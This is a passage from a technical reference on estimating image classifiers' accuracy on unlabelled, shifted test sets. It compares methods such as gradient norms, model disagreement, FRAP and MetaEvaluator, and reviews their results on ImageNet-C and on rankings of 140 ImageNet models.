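A model's response to further training can also serve as a proxy. Projection norm labels the test images with the model's own predictions, trains a network on them, and measures how far that network's weights are from those of a network trained on source data. A larger distance predicts lower accuracy. This takes one training run per test set, or 95 runs to evaluate one model on ImageNet-C.

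*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) avoids the training run by computing only the first gradient, the direction in which training would begin to change the weights. The method has three steps.

1. Give each test image a provisional label. This is the predicted class if the confidence exceeds 0.5, and a class drawn at random otherwise.
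2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the last layer's weights. For class $k$ it is

$$G_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{ik} - \tilde y_{ik})\,h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the image's feature vector and $\tilde y_{ik}$ is 1 if its provisional label is $k$ and 0 otherwise.

3. Combine all the entries of the gradient into one number, $\big(\sum |G|^{0.3}\big)^{1/0.3}$, which should rise as accuracy falls.

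Confident predictions contribute little to the score. For an image with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the provisional label is the first class, and the differences in the formula are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. If the confidence is below 0.5, the label is chosen at random and may be a class to which the model gives almost no probability, with a difference close to −1. The score therefore depends heavily on how many images fall below the threshold, which makes it similar to average thresholded confidence. It also depends on the features, and contributions from different images can cancel before the final step.

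The small exponent gives more weight to gradients that are spread over many entries. A gradient with one entry of 1 and three of 0 scores 1, while one with four entries of 0.25 scores about 25. With an exponent of 2, the first gradient would score higher.

The theoretical support is limited. Xie and colleagues prove that with true labels the gradient's size can't exceed the average of $(1 - p_{\text{true}})$ times the size of the features. This leaves room for a large gradient when the model is wrong but doesn't guarantee one, and the method has no true labels. Their motivating example is a regression in which the model has slope $c$ and the correct slopes are $\theta_s$ on source data and $\theta_t$ on test data. With labels generated by the source relation, they write the gradient as proportional to

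$$(c - \theta_t) + (\theta_t - \theta_s)$$

and interpret the terms as the model's distance from the best test solution and the difference between the two domains. But $\theta_t$ cancels, leaving $c - \theta_s$. A model that fits the source data perfectly would have a gradient of zero however much the correct slope had changed. The collapsed goldfish model has the same problem, since its provisional labels match its confident predictions and leave almost no gradient.

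The method needs neither training data nor a validation set, though estimating accuracy still requires a fitted line. Because the formula for $G_k$ uses only features and probabilities, it adds little computation beyond running the model. Xie and colleagues report that their method took up to 80% less time than projection norm on average. Changing the threshold from 0.5 has little effect on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where $R^2$ stayed between 0.959 and 0.972 for thresholds from 0 to 0.9. On Office-31, a collection of office objects from different image sources, $R^2$ ranged from 0.11 to 0.69.

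### Disagreement between models

A second network trained on the same data can reveal a classifier's errors, because the two are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. The simplest method is to train another copy of the classifier with a different random seed and estimate the error rate as the share of test images on which the two copies disagree. This doesn't require fitting a line to relate disagreement to accuracy.

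The estimate is exact under a condition that follows from counting. If each copy has error rate $e$, both are wrong on a share $b$ of the images, and they choose the same wrong class on a share $g$, then

$$\text{disagreement} = 2(e - b) + (b - g) = 2e - b - g$$

This equals $e$ when $g = e - b$, that is, when the two copies predict the same wrong class as often as one particular copy is wrong and the other is right. For example, two copies with 40% error might both be wrong on 30% of the images and predict the same wrong class on 10%. They then disagree on 40%, which matches their error. If a corruption pushes both copies towards the same wrong class and raises that 10% to 25%, they disagree on only 25% of the images, and the accuracy estimate is 15 points too high.

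*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* addresses these shared mistakes. It trains several networks to check the model and marks an image as misclassified if their majority vote differs from the model's prediction. The next round of training includes the marked images, labelled with the majority vote, so that the new networks keep disagreeing with the model on those images and may find more errors. The estimated accuracy is the share of images left unmarked after the last round.

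The check networks can be wrong about a difficult image as long as they are wrong in different ways, because they will then rarely agree with the model. They do have to be right where the model is right, which is easier, according to the paper, because they learn from the same training data. The approach suits corrupted images, since methods that adapt a network to unlabelled images can often improve its predictions on them. However, it requires new training for every test set. With five networks and five rounds, the 95 sets would take 2,375 training runs.

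Agreement-on-the-line, which Baek, Jiang, Raghunathan and Kolter proposed in 2022, uses a collection of models. On many shifts, the models' accuracies on source and test data lie close to a straight line after probit rescaling. When they do, the rates at which pairs of models agree on source and test data tend to lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no test labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's test accuracy from its validation accuracy.

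If the agreement line has slope 1 and intercept −0.8 on the probit scale, a pair of models that agrees on 90% of the source images would agree on about 68% of the test images, and a model with 76% validation accuracy would have an estimated test accuracy of 46%. This line is fitted across models for one test set, whereas the lines in the rest of this reference are fitted across test sets for one model. Evaluating one model on ImageNet-C would therefore require fitting 95 lines and running every model in the collection on all 95 sets.

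### Fused reference alignment

In FRAP (Fused Reference Alignment Prediction), Li and colleagues replace the copy with a vision-language model, either CLIP or SigLIP. Both were trained on far more varied images than the classifier under test, which FRAP calls the base model, so they should make different mistakes from it.

FRAP first writes accuracy as the average dot product of the base model's probabilities $p_b$ and the one-hot true label. Strictly, this is the average probability of the true class, not the share of correct predictions. FRAP then constructs a substitute for the missing label.

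1. **Run both models on the test images.** CLIP returns a similarity between the image and the text description of each class. If the best class has a similarity of 0.3 and the other 999 have 0.2, an ordinary softmax gives the best class a probability of only 0.1%. After division by a temperature of 0.01, the probability is 96%.
2. **Choose the temperature.** FRAP adjusts $\tau$ by gradient descent until CLIP's probabilities $p_r$ are as close as possible to the base model's, averaged over the test set. The measure of closeness is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and $\log 2$ for distributions with no class in common. Neither model's weights change.
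3. **Fuse the predictions.** Each model's weight is proportional to its confidence:

$$\hat p = \alpha\, p_b + (1-\alpha)\, p_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\max p_b}{\max p_b + \max p_r}$$

4. **Score each image** by the dot product $s = p_b \cdot \hat p$.
5. **Apply a threshold.** FRAP sets a threshold for these scores on the source validation set, as average thresholded confidence does for confidences. The share of test images at or below it is the estimated error.

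In a two-class example, the base model gives the first class a probability of 0.8. The score is 0.65 if CLIP gives that class 0.7, and 0.54 if CLIP gives it 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the prediction would count as right in the first case and wrong in the second. Li and colleagues found that removing the threshold raised the average error over 18 test settings from 6.53 to 10.04 points.

To check how much FRAP depends on a good reference, they replaced CLIP's output with random probabilities. The average error rose only to 8.10 points, which they took as evidence of robustness. Writing out the score suggests a simpler explanation:

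$$s = \alpha\,\|p_b\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\; p_b\cdot p_r$$

The first term measures how certain the base model is, and only the second compares the two models. With a random reference, the second term adds no useful information, so FRAP becomes close to average thresholded confidence. The results fit this explanation. Average thresholded confidence had an average error of 8.45 points in the same comparison, and its error was within 2 points of random-reference FRAP's in each of the 18 settings. In ten of them, including ImageNet-C, the random reference gave smaller errors than CLIP. CLIP has a lower average error mostly because of large gains on the CIFAR sets and on four tests with new subtypes of familiar classes.

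Li and colleagues also tested the other parts of the method. The errors are in percentage points, averaged over the 18 settings.

| Method | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the reference model's predictions as true labels | 10.32 | 9.21 |
| FRAP with a fixed temperature | 6.61 | 5.65 |
| FRAP with the learned temperature | 6.53 | 7.32 |

Fusion is clearly more accurate than using the reference model alone. The gap is widest on a satellite image collection, where CLIP's own labels gave an error of 41 points and FRAP's error was 3.4. The evidence for the learned temperature is weaker, because it made almost no difference for CLIP and increased the error for SigLIP. Li and colleagues argue that it is still needed for reference models whose temperature nobody has tuned.

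Learning the temperature has another drawback when the base model does badly. If the two models disagree on most images, sharp predictions from CLIP diverge widely from the base model's, and flattening them reduces the divergence. With ten classes and fully confident models, completely flat CLIP predictions are closer to the base model's on average than sharp ones when the models agree on fewer than about 24% of the images. Flat predictions contribute nothing to the score, so the method can lose the information from CLIP on the test sets where the base model is least accurate.

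With a fixed temperature, FRAP can detect failures that the prediction matrix doesn't show. When the goldfish model is given an image of a frog, and CLIP classifies it correctly with confidence 0.9, the score is 0.51, compared with 0.94 for an image of a goldfish on which both models agree. Comparison with CLIP would also detect a model that swaps cats and dogs. FRAP needs the class names, labelled validation data and one run of the vision-language model on each test set, but no retraining.

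### MetaEvaluator

Most scores in this section need a new line for each model. MetaEvaluator, which Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, propose for image classifiers and for models that write database queries, trains one regression network on many models and adapts it to each new one. Its estimate is

$$\hat a = g_\theta(\text{SD}, c_m)$$

where the weights $\theta$ are the same for all models, and $c_m$ is a "context vector" of 512 numbers that belongs to model $m$. The shift descriptor SD contains three distances between the model's features on its training data and on the test set. One is the Fréchet distance. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the test features are relative to the variation in training, so it emphasises rare images. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the features onto many directions and averages the difference along each.

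The training data pair shift descriptors with measured accuracies for many models and labelled test sets. Pham and colleagues produced about 2.5 million images by using a diffusion model to edit the lighting, materials, camera position, background or weather in existing photographs. They used CLIP to remove images that no longer matched their labels. They then drew 30,000 test sets of 10,000 examples each from this collection and a similar one of database queries. Training alternates between two steps.

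1. For each model in the pool, keep $\theta$ fixed and adjust $c_m$ to reduce the error of the estimates on one group of labelled sets.
2. Keep all the context vectors fixed and adjust $\theta$ to reduce the error on another group of labelled sets.

The shared network learns how accuracy usually falls as the distances grow, and the context vector encodes how a particular model differs from that pattern.

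Each new model gets a fresh context vector. Running the model on labelled reference sets gives its own pairs of descriptor and accuracy, and about three gradient steps fit the vector to those pairs while $\theta$ stays fixed. The network can then estimate the model's accuracy on an unlabelled test set. Pham and colleagues report that the method takes about three hours once, then one to two minutes for each new model, whereas methods that retrain take roughly three hours per model.

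MetaEvaluator needs no labels for the final test set, but adapting it to a new model requires labelled reference sets and the model's original training data, which many developers don't release. The reference labels must use the new model's classes, so a classifier for 200 bird species would need labelled birds. The same data could be used to fit an ordinary line for the new model, as in the Fréchet method. MetaEvaluator may need only a few labelled sets, though, because its shared network has already learned the usual shape of the relation.

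Once the context vector is fixed, the estimate for a given model depends only on the three distances. If fog and pixelation shifted the model's features equally far on all three, MetaEvaluator would estimate the same accuracy for both test sets, even if the model were much more accurate on one of them.

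## How well the proxies agree with accuracy on corrupted images

For most networks, nearly every proxy ranks the 95 ImageNet-C sets by accuracy in almost the right order. The proxies differ more on a few networks, and in how far their estimates are from the measured accuracy.

### Two networks on the 95 sets

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested EfficientNet-B2 and Inception-v4, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They computed five proxies on every test set and correlated each with accuracy.

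| Proxy | EfficientNet-B2, Pearson | EfficientNet-B2, Spearman | Inception-v4, Pearson | Inception-v4, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Effective invariance | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.970 |
| Consistency invariance | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.963 |

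If scores and accuracies were jointly normal, a Spearman correlation of 0.993 would mean that the score put about 160 of the 4,465 pairs of test sets in the wrong order, and a correlation of 0.939 would mean about 480. Every Pearson correlation in the table is lower than the Spearman correlation beside it, so the relation between score and accuracy is somewhat curved.

Thresholded confidence has the lowest rank correlation of the five proxies for EfficientNet-B2 and the highest for Inception-v4. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this reversal. One possible reason is that thresholding uses only the share of images above a single confidence value, so its performance depends heavily on where that value lies for a given network. The invariance scores require a second run of the model on altered images, and they did worse than average confidence for both networks. For EfficientNet-B2, effective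 invariance had a slightly lower Pearson correlation than thresholding but a higher rank correlation.

Liu and colleagues repeated the calculation with vicinal averaging, which replaces each image's score with an average over images that get similar predictions. Of the 20 correlations, 15 rose and 5 fell, and none changed by more than 0.010.

### Twelve proxies on four pools

In October 2025 Deng and colleagues published a much broader comparison. For ImageNet-C and the 30 sets of 3D corruptions they used five networks: DenseNet-121, the transformer ViT, ConvNeXt, and two CLIP models, whose image encoders are a transformer and a ConvNeXt. They used three networks each for corrupted CIFAR-10 and for corrupted images of the 200 bird species. The table gives the $R^2$ between proxy and accuracy, averaged over networks.

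| Proxy | ImageNet-C | 3D corruptions | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.956 |
| Class transport distance | 0.931 | 0.875 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| Average confidence | 0.876 | 0.956 | 0.891 | 0.772 |
| Information maximisation | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.874 | 0.953 | 0.902 | 0.745 |
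| ClassEntropy | 0.873 | 0.851 | 0.951 | 0.641 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.862 | 0.788 | 0.950 | 0.942 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.859 | 0.985 | 0.902 | 0.761 |
| Negative entropy | 0.831 | 0.916 | 0.888 | 0.769 |
| MaNo | 0.814 | 0.934 | 0.892 | 0.889 |
| Average energy | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.796 |

Two of the 3D averages differ from the published ones. The paper prints 0.903 for ClassEntropy and 0.840 for SoftmaxCorr, but its own results for the five networks average 0.851 and 0.788.

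The nuclear norm is the steadiest of the twelve proxies. It has the highest $R^2$ in 8 of the 16 combinations of network and pool, and its lowest $R^2$ is 0.964. Confidence optimal transport never falls below 0.944. Every other proxy drops below 0.8 at least once.

Small differences between $R^2$ values in the table mean little, because two proxies that rank every test set identically can differ by 0.05. For a fixed model, the difference of confidences and average confidence differ only by a constant, yet their $R^2$ values for one of the bird classifiers, a ResNet-50, are 0.804 and 0.861. The likely cause is the probit rescaling, which is nonlinear and so affects the scores differently after the constant shifts them.

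$R^2$ also doesn't show the direction of a relation. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy under shift, meta-distribution energy had a very high $R^2$ on a set of art images although its correlation with accuracy had the wrong sign. Deng and colleagues also computed Spearman correlations, which would show such a reversal.

The bird results depend heavily on whether a score counts predicted classes or averages probabilities. For the ResNet-50, ClassEntropy, which averages, reached an $R^2$ of 0.458, while class transport distance, which counts, reached 0.967. This may be because a network that splits probability between similar species can keep its average prediction spread evenly across them when its top predictions fall on only a few.

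Average energy is the least reliable proxy on the two ImageNet pools. For ViT, its $R^2$ was 0.670 on ImageNet-C and 0.081 on the 3D corruptions, where average confidence had an $R^2$ of 0.983. Changes in the overall level of the logits may explain this.

### Why ConvNeXt lowers the confidence scores

One network accounts for most of the gap between the nuclear norm and the confidence scores on ImageNet-C.

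| Proxy | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-C | Average of the other four, ImageNet-C | ConvNeXt, 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.543 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.409 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| Negative entropy | 0.355 | 0.951 | 0.939 |
| Class transport distance | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.791 |
| Information maximisation | 0.449 | 0.982 | 0.962 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.734 | 0.894 | 0.589 |
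| Confidence optimal transport | 0.957 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.967 | 0.985 | 0.976 |

Without ConvNeXt, the nuclear norm's lead over thresholded confidence shrinks from 0.122 to 0.013. For the CLIP model with a ConvNeXt encoder, thresholded confidence is slightly ahead of the nuclear norm, at 0.976 against 0.964.

Deng and colleagues don't explain the failure, but their results point to ConvNeXt's training as a likely factor. The architecture alone is not the cause, because average confidence reached 0.964 for the CLIP model with the same kind of encoder. The same ConvNeXt also did well on the 3D corruptions, so the failure probably comes from corruption types that appear only in ImageNet-C, such as noise.

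A single corruption type could lower $R^2$ substantially. Suppose 90 test sets have accuracies spread evenly from 20% to 80%, and average confidence, in percent, is exactly 38 plus 0.6 times the accuracy, so $R^2$ is 1. Adding the five severities of one more corruption, each with 15% accuracy and 80% average confidence, lowers the $R^2$ over all 95 sets to about 0.6.

The nuclear norm can still place those five sets correctly if the network's wrong predictions fall mostly in a few classes. If the network predicted only 100 of the 1,000 classes, equally often and with full confidence, its nuclear norm score would be 0.32 instead of 1, and its accuracy could be at most 10%. The 0.918 for class transport distance supports this explanation.

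Information maximisation also includes a term for spread, yet it fails almost as badly as the confidence scores. In its formula, a rise in confidence can offset a loss of spread. If confidence varies a lot between test sets and spread varies less, the confidence term dominates the score, so its errors carry over.

Averaging several confidence scores is one way to avoid depending on a single bad one. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrated several scores separately for each class and found that an ensemble of them gave the most accurate estimates on natural and medical images. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, however, all six confidence scores fail, so their average would probably fail too.

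### Where combined measures do not win

Deng and colleagues conclude that measures combining confidence and spread consistently outperform measures that use only one of the two. Their results support this for the nuclear norm on three of the four pools and for confidence optimal transport on two, but not for all the combined measures. On ImageNet-C, SoftmaxCorr and information maximisation did slightly worse than average confidence, and worse than class transport distance, which uses spread alone.

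The clearest exception is the 3D pool, where thresholded confidence had the highest $R^2$ for all five networks. It averaged 0.985, against 0.975 for the nuclear norm, and its lead ranged from 0.003 to 0.016. These differences are small and come from only 30 test sets, and the five results are not independent because all the networks were tested on the same sets. Still, combining the two signals brought no benefit here.

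The choice of corruptions may explain this. Four of the six 3D types are blurs and none is noise. In earlier experiments, noise led networks to put almost every image into one class. If the 3D corruptions rarely cause such a collapse, measuring the spread of predictions across classes adds little to measuring confidence. The two scores that use spread alone did worse on this pool than on ImageNet-C, which is consistent with this explanation.

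When Deng and colleagues made the classes of ImageNet-C unequal in size, the four combined measures still followed ViT's accuracy as long as the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common one. Below that ratio they became less reliable, but average confidence did not. ClassEntropy and class transport distance did poorly at every level of imbalance. The nuclear norm's lead on the standard pool therefore depends partly on ImageNet-C having the same number of images in every class.

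### Errors in percentage points

In the most recent results on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far each estimate was from the true accuracy. They used DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C and its 200-class version, and DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 for the CIFAR pools. They trained each with three random seeds and evaluated checkpoints from different stages of training. Each pool has 95 test sets, and the errors below are averages in percentage points.

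| Method | ImageNet-C | 200-class ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COTT (thresholded optimal transport) | 2.14 | 4.38 | 9.56 | 13.66 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 2.57 | 3.36 | 14.11 | 19.48 |
| COT (confidence optimal transport) | 2.67 | 3.02 | 8.99 | 13.73 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 3.74 | 6.14 | 7.68 | 17.87 |
| Thresholded negative entropy | 4.07 | 6.86 | 14.23 | 19.62 |
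| FRAP with CLIP | 4.76 | 9.98 | 3.24 | 11.42 |
| Projection norm, adapted | 4.98 | 4.96 | 5.14 | 12.33 |
| Disagreement between two copies | 7.73 | 30.22 | 8.62 | 16.94 |
| Average confidence | 8.14 | 7.99 | 14.17 | 21.26 |
| Difference of confidences | 8.96 | 9.06 | 14.16 | 21.39 |
| Importance re-weighting | 11.09 | 11.53 | 14.24 | 21.30 |

On ImageNet-C, COTT's error of 2.14 points is about the error expected from labelling 350 random images per test set. Average confidence is only as accurate as labelling about 24 images. The errors for average and thresholded confidence are close to the 8.5 and 2.5 points that Garg and colleagues found four years earlier for a DenseNet-121 with temperature scaling.

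Importance re-weighting sorts the source images into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and averages those accuracies, weighted by the share of test images in each bin. This amounts to average confidence after a thorough recalibration on source data, yet its error on ImageNet-C is 3 points larger than that of average confidence. Evidently, a prediction made with confidence 0.9 is right less often on a corrupted image than on a clean one, and recalibrating on clean images cannot correct that.

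The difference of confidences also did slightly worse than average confidence, which would happen if the networks were underconfident by about 0.8 points on validation data.

COT's class quotas cut the error to 2.67 points, from 8.14 with average confidence. Part of that gain may be accidental, because COT tends to underestimate accuracy in small batches, which would offset some of the overconfidence.

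### Why the order changes on CIFAR-10-C

Thresholded confidence is among the best methods on ImageNet-C but no better than average confidence on CIFAR-10-C, where both are off by about 14 points. The position of the threshold may explain much of this difference. If a CIFAR-10 network is 95% accurate on validation data, its threshold is the confidence that 95% of validation images exceed, which is low for that network. Many wrong predictions on corrupted images will still be above the threshold and count as correct. For an ImageNet network with 76% accuracy, only 76% of validation images exceed the threshold, so a moderate loss of confidence moves many more images below it.

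FRAP, which compares the network's predictions with those of a vision-language model, has the smallest error on CIFAR-10-C. Li and colleagues also report several variants, which show how much the result depends on the details. "Learned" means that FRAP adjusts the temperature of the vision-language model to match the network under test.

| Version | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, learned temperature | 4.76 | 3.24 |
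| CLIP, fixed temperature of 0.01 | 3.11 | 8.01 |
| CLIP, learned temperature, no threshold | 9.16 | 7.26 |
| SigLIP, learned temperature | 3.74 | 7.68 |
| SigLIP, fixed temperature | 3.57 | 5.67 |
| Random probabilities instead of CLIP | 2.99 | 12.61 |
| CLIP's predictions treated as true labels | 7.08 | 10.49 |

Replacing CLIP with random probabilities raises FRAP's error on CIFAR-10-C from 3.24 to 12.61 points, so the vision-language model clearly helps there. On ImageNet-C, the random reference does better than either real one. FRAP with random probabilities is close to plain thresholded confidence, which already works well on ImageNet-C. CLIP also has to choose among 1,000 classes on ImageNet-C, many of them hard to tell apart, and its mistakes add to the error. It is a more useful check on CIFAR-10-C, which has only ten everyday classes.

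However, the lead on CIFAR-10-C depends on one combination of reference model and temperature. Fixing CLIP's temperature at 0.01 more than doubles the error, and SigLIP does better with a fixed temperature than with a learned one. Someone without test labels could not directly tell which version to choose.

CIFAR-100-C is harder for all of these methods. Every error in the main comparison is at least 11 points, although four simpler variants had smaller errors. Using SigLIP's predictions as labels gave the smallest error, 7.05 points, followed by FRAP with CLIP's similarities left unscaled, at 7.15 points.

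### Comparing correlation with error

Xie and colleagues, in their work on gradients, also measured $R^2$ on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, using ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50. Their results can be compared with those of the two larger studies. Of Deng and colleagues' ImageNet-C results, the table includes only those for DenseNet-121, because Li and colleagues tested the same architecture.

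| Proxy | ImageNet-C: $R^2$, Deng | $R^2$, Xie | Error, Li | CIFAR-10-C: $R^2$, Deng | $R^2$, Xie | Error, Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.963 | 0.981 | 8.14 | 0.891 | 0.916 | 14.17 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.977 | 0.976 | 2.57 | 0.902 | 0.926 | 14.11 |
| COT | 0.990 | – | 2.67 | 0.986 | – | 8.99 |
| Projection norm | – | 0.980 | 4.98 | – | 0.947 | 5.14 |
| Disagreement | – | – | 7.73 | – | 0.785 | 8.62 |

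Xie and colleagues found that average confidence fits accuracy on ImageNet-C as well as the nuclear norm does in the larger comparison, with an $R^2$ of 0.981 and a Spearman correlation of 0.993. Their gradient score had an $R^2$ of 0.986. The Fréchet distance had an $R^2$ of only 0.855 but a Spearman correlation of 0.979, so it ranks the sets well, but its relationship with accuracy is curved. With only ResNets in the experiment, there would be little reason to prefer the nuclear norm to average confidence.

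Average confidence can correlate strongly with accuracy and still be off by 8 points, as in the error study, because it is consistently too high on corrupted images. This bias doesn't lower the correlation, and a fitted line would mostly remove it. If accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, an $R^2$ of 0.981 leaves an average error of about 2.2 points around the line, nearly the same as COTT achieves without one. This assumes that the line fits new test sets as well as the labelled ones used to find it.

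The contrast is sharper on CIFAR-10-C, where average confidence had a Spearman correlation of 0.991 with accuracy in the gradient paper but an error of 14 points in the FRAP paper. Disagreement between two copies of a network had the lowest $R^2$ of the nine proxies Xie and colleagues tested on that dataset, but a smaller error in the FRAP paper than average or thresholded confidence. Based on these results, average confidence is the better choice for finding which conditions hurt a model most, and disagreement is better for estimating the accuracy itself when it isn't possible to fit a line.

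The error also depends on which networks are tested. *ALSA* reported an error of 6.57 points for average confidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, less than half the figure from Li and colleagues, who included checkpoints from several stages of training. A network's overconfidence can evidently change the error more than the choice between two similar proxies does.

Confidence optimal transport is the only method near the top in both of the larger studies. The error comparison omits the nuclear norm, which would have needed a fitted line, and the comparison of twelve proxies omits COTT and FRAP. Li and colleagues also did not test ConvNeXt, on which thresholded confidence had an $R^2$ of only 0.409. The 2.57-point error of thresholded confidence on ImageNet-C therefore comes from two networks on which it works well, and could be much larger on a network like ConvNeXt.

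## Ordering test sets is not ordering models

The correlations on ImageNet-C measure how well a proxy tracks one fixed model's accuracy across test sets. Someone choosing among several models needs to know which is most accurate on a single unlabelled test set. A proxy can order the test sets perfectly for every model and still rank the models wrongly on every test set.

### Two models and three test sets

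Suppose models A and B run on the same three corrupted test sets.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Average confidence of A | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of B | 75% | 55% | 35% |
| Average confidence of B | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

For each model, confidence and accuracy lie exactly on a rising line, so Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are both 1. But B is 5 points more accurate on every test set, while A is 8 points more confident, so choosing the more confident model is wrong on all three test sets. Pooling the six pairs of confidence and accuracy hides this problem, because their Pearson correlation is still 0.89. It is high because accuracy varies far more between the test sets than between the models.

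In general, suppose the score of model $m$ is $h_m(a)$, where $a$ is its accuracy on the test set and $h_m$ is an increasing function. The score then orders the test sets perfectly for every model, but $h_A$ and $h_B$ can be different functions. With accuracy in percent, they are

$$h_A(a) = 0.2750 + 0.0075\,a, \qquad h_B(a) = 0.1575 + 0.0075\,a$$

so B would have to be more than 15.7 points more accurate than A to have the higher average confidence.

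A separate fitted line for each model would convert these confidences into the right accuracies, and therefore the right ranking. But fitting lines for 140 models on all 95 ImageNet-C sets would take 665 million predictions, and each line would also have to hold on the new test set.

A method can also rank models correctly but fail to order test sets. Accuracy on the source validation set ranks A and B correctly if B is also more accurate on that set. But for a single model, this accuracy is the same whatever the test set, so it can't order test sets.

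### Why the difference of confidences ranks models differently

The difference of confidences adds one number to a model's average confidence:

$$\text{DoC}_m(D) = \text{AC}_m(D) + c_m, \qquad c_m = \text{accuracy}_{m,\text{val}} - \text{AC}_{m,\text{val}}$$

The number $c_m$ depends on the model but not on the test set $D$. For one model, the two proxies therefore put any collection of test sets in the same order. For two models on one test set,

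$$\text{DoC}_B - \text{DoC}_A = (\text{AC}_B - \text{AC}_A) + (c_B - c_A)$$

and the last term can reverse the ranking. Suppose A has 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.90 on validation data, and B has 82% and 0.80. Then $c_A$ is −0.10 and $c_B$ is +0.02. The difference of confidences gives 70, 55 and 40% for A and 74, 59 and 44% for B, which puts B ahead on all three test sets.

Whether each proxy works depends on the models' calibration gaps, meaning average confidence minus accuracy. Average confidence ranks two models correctly if their gaps on the test set are similar enough. A's gaps are 10, 15 and 20 points and B's are −3, 2 and 7. A's gap is always 13 points larger, which exceeds B's 5-point lead in accuracy, so average confidence wrongly ranks A above B. The difference of confidences requires only that the gaps have grown by similar amounts since validation. They have grown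 by 0, 5 and 10 points for A and by −1, 4 and 9 for B, a difference of one point, so this proxy ranks B first.

Calibration gaps differ widely between real models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six ImageNet architectures and found that the three newest were underconfident on clean images, unlike the older networks in earlier studies. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 9.4 points, while ViT had 81.8% and 3.8 points. If ConvNeXt is underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 76.8%. ViT's must be at least 78.0%, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error. Average confidence would then rank ViT first, although ConvNeXt is 4.4 points more accurate.

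The difference of confidences avoids this error on clean validation images, where it equals accuracy by construction. Under shift, its error depends on how much the gap between each model's confidence and accuracy grows. Hekler and colleagues found that confidence rose relative to accuracy for all six architectures, slightly for the newer ones and more for the older ones. On strongly shifted images, the difference of confidences should therefore overestimate the older models' accuracy by more.

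On ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet, the two groups behaved more alike. Calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. Since the newer models started out underconfident, confidence rose relative to accuracy by a similar amount in both groups, so the difference of confidences should rank models well on this test set.

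### Rankings of 140 ImageNet models

Liu and colleagues tested this on 140 ImageNet models and six test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R (artistic renderings), ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet (objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints), ImageNet-A (photographs that models tend to misclassify) and images with Gaussian blur at severity five. The table gives Spearman correlations between proxy and accuracy, first for the plain proxy and then with vicinal averaging, which replaces each image's score with an average over similarly classified images.

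| Test set | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Effective invariance | Consistency invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.501 → 0.513 | 0.979 → 0.984 | 0.990 → 0.993 | 0.884 → 0.881 | 0.870 → 0.887 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.625 → 0.736 | 0.862 → 0.894 | 0.887 → 0.946 | 0.814 → 0.931 | 0.729 → 0.854 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.711 → 0.728 | 0.919 → 0.931 | 0.915 → 0.953 | 0.853 → 0.871 | 0.820 → 0.840 |
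| ObjectNet | 0.777 → 0.814 | 0.834 → 0.868 | 0.860 → 0.876 | 0.949 → 0.972 | 0.946 → 0.962 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.464 → 0.503 | 0.761 → 0.797 | 0.436 → 0.481 | 0.645 → 0.692 | 0.617 → 0.722 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.730 → 0.741 | 0.776 → 0.821 | 0.867 → 0.890 | 0.831 → 0.857 | 0.793 → 0.802 |

When models are ranked on ImageNet-R, average confidence has a rank correlation of 0.625 with accuracy, and the difference of confidences has one of 0.862. Both proxies scored 0.988 when they ordered the 95 corrupted sets for Inception-v4. The difference of confidences adds one constant per model, which has no effect on the order of test sets for a single model but can greatly change the ranking of models. It improves the correlation most on ImageNet-V2 (by 0.478), where the validation gap is most likely to carry over, and least on the blurred images (by 0.046).

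Correlations can be low on synthetic shifts as well as natural ones. On the Gaussian blur set from ImageNet-C, average confidence ranks the models with a correlation of only 0.730.

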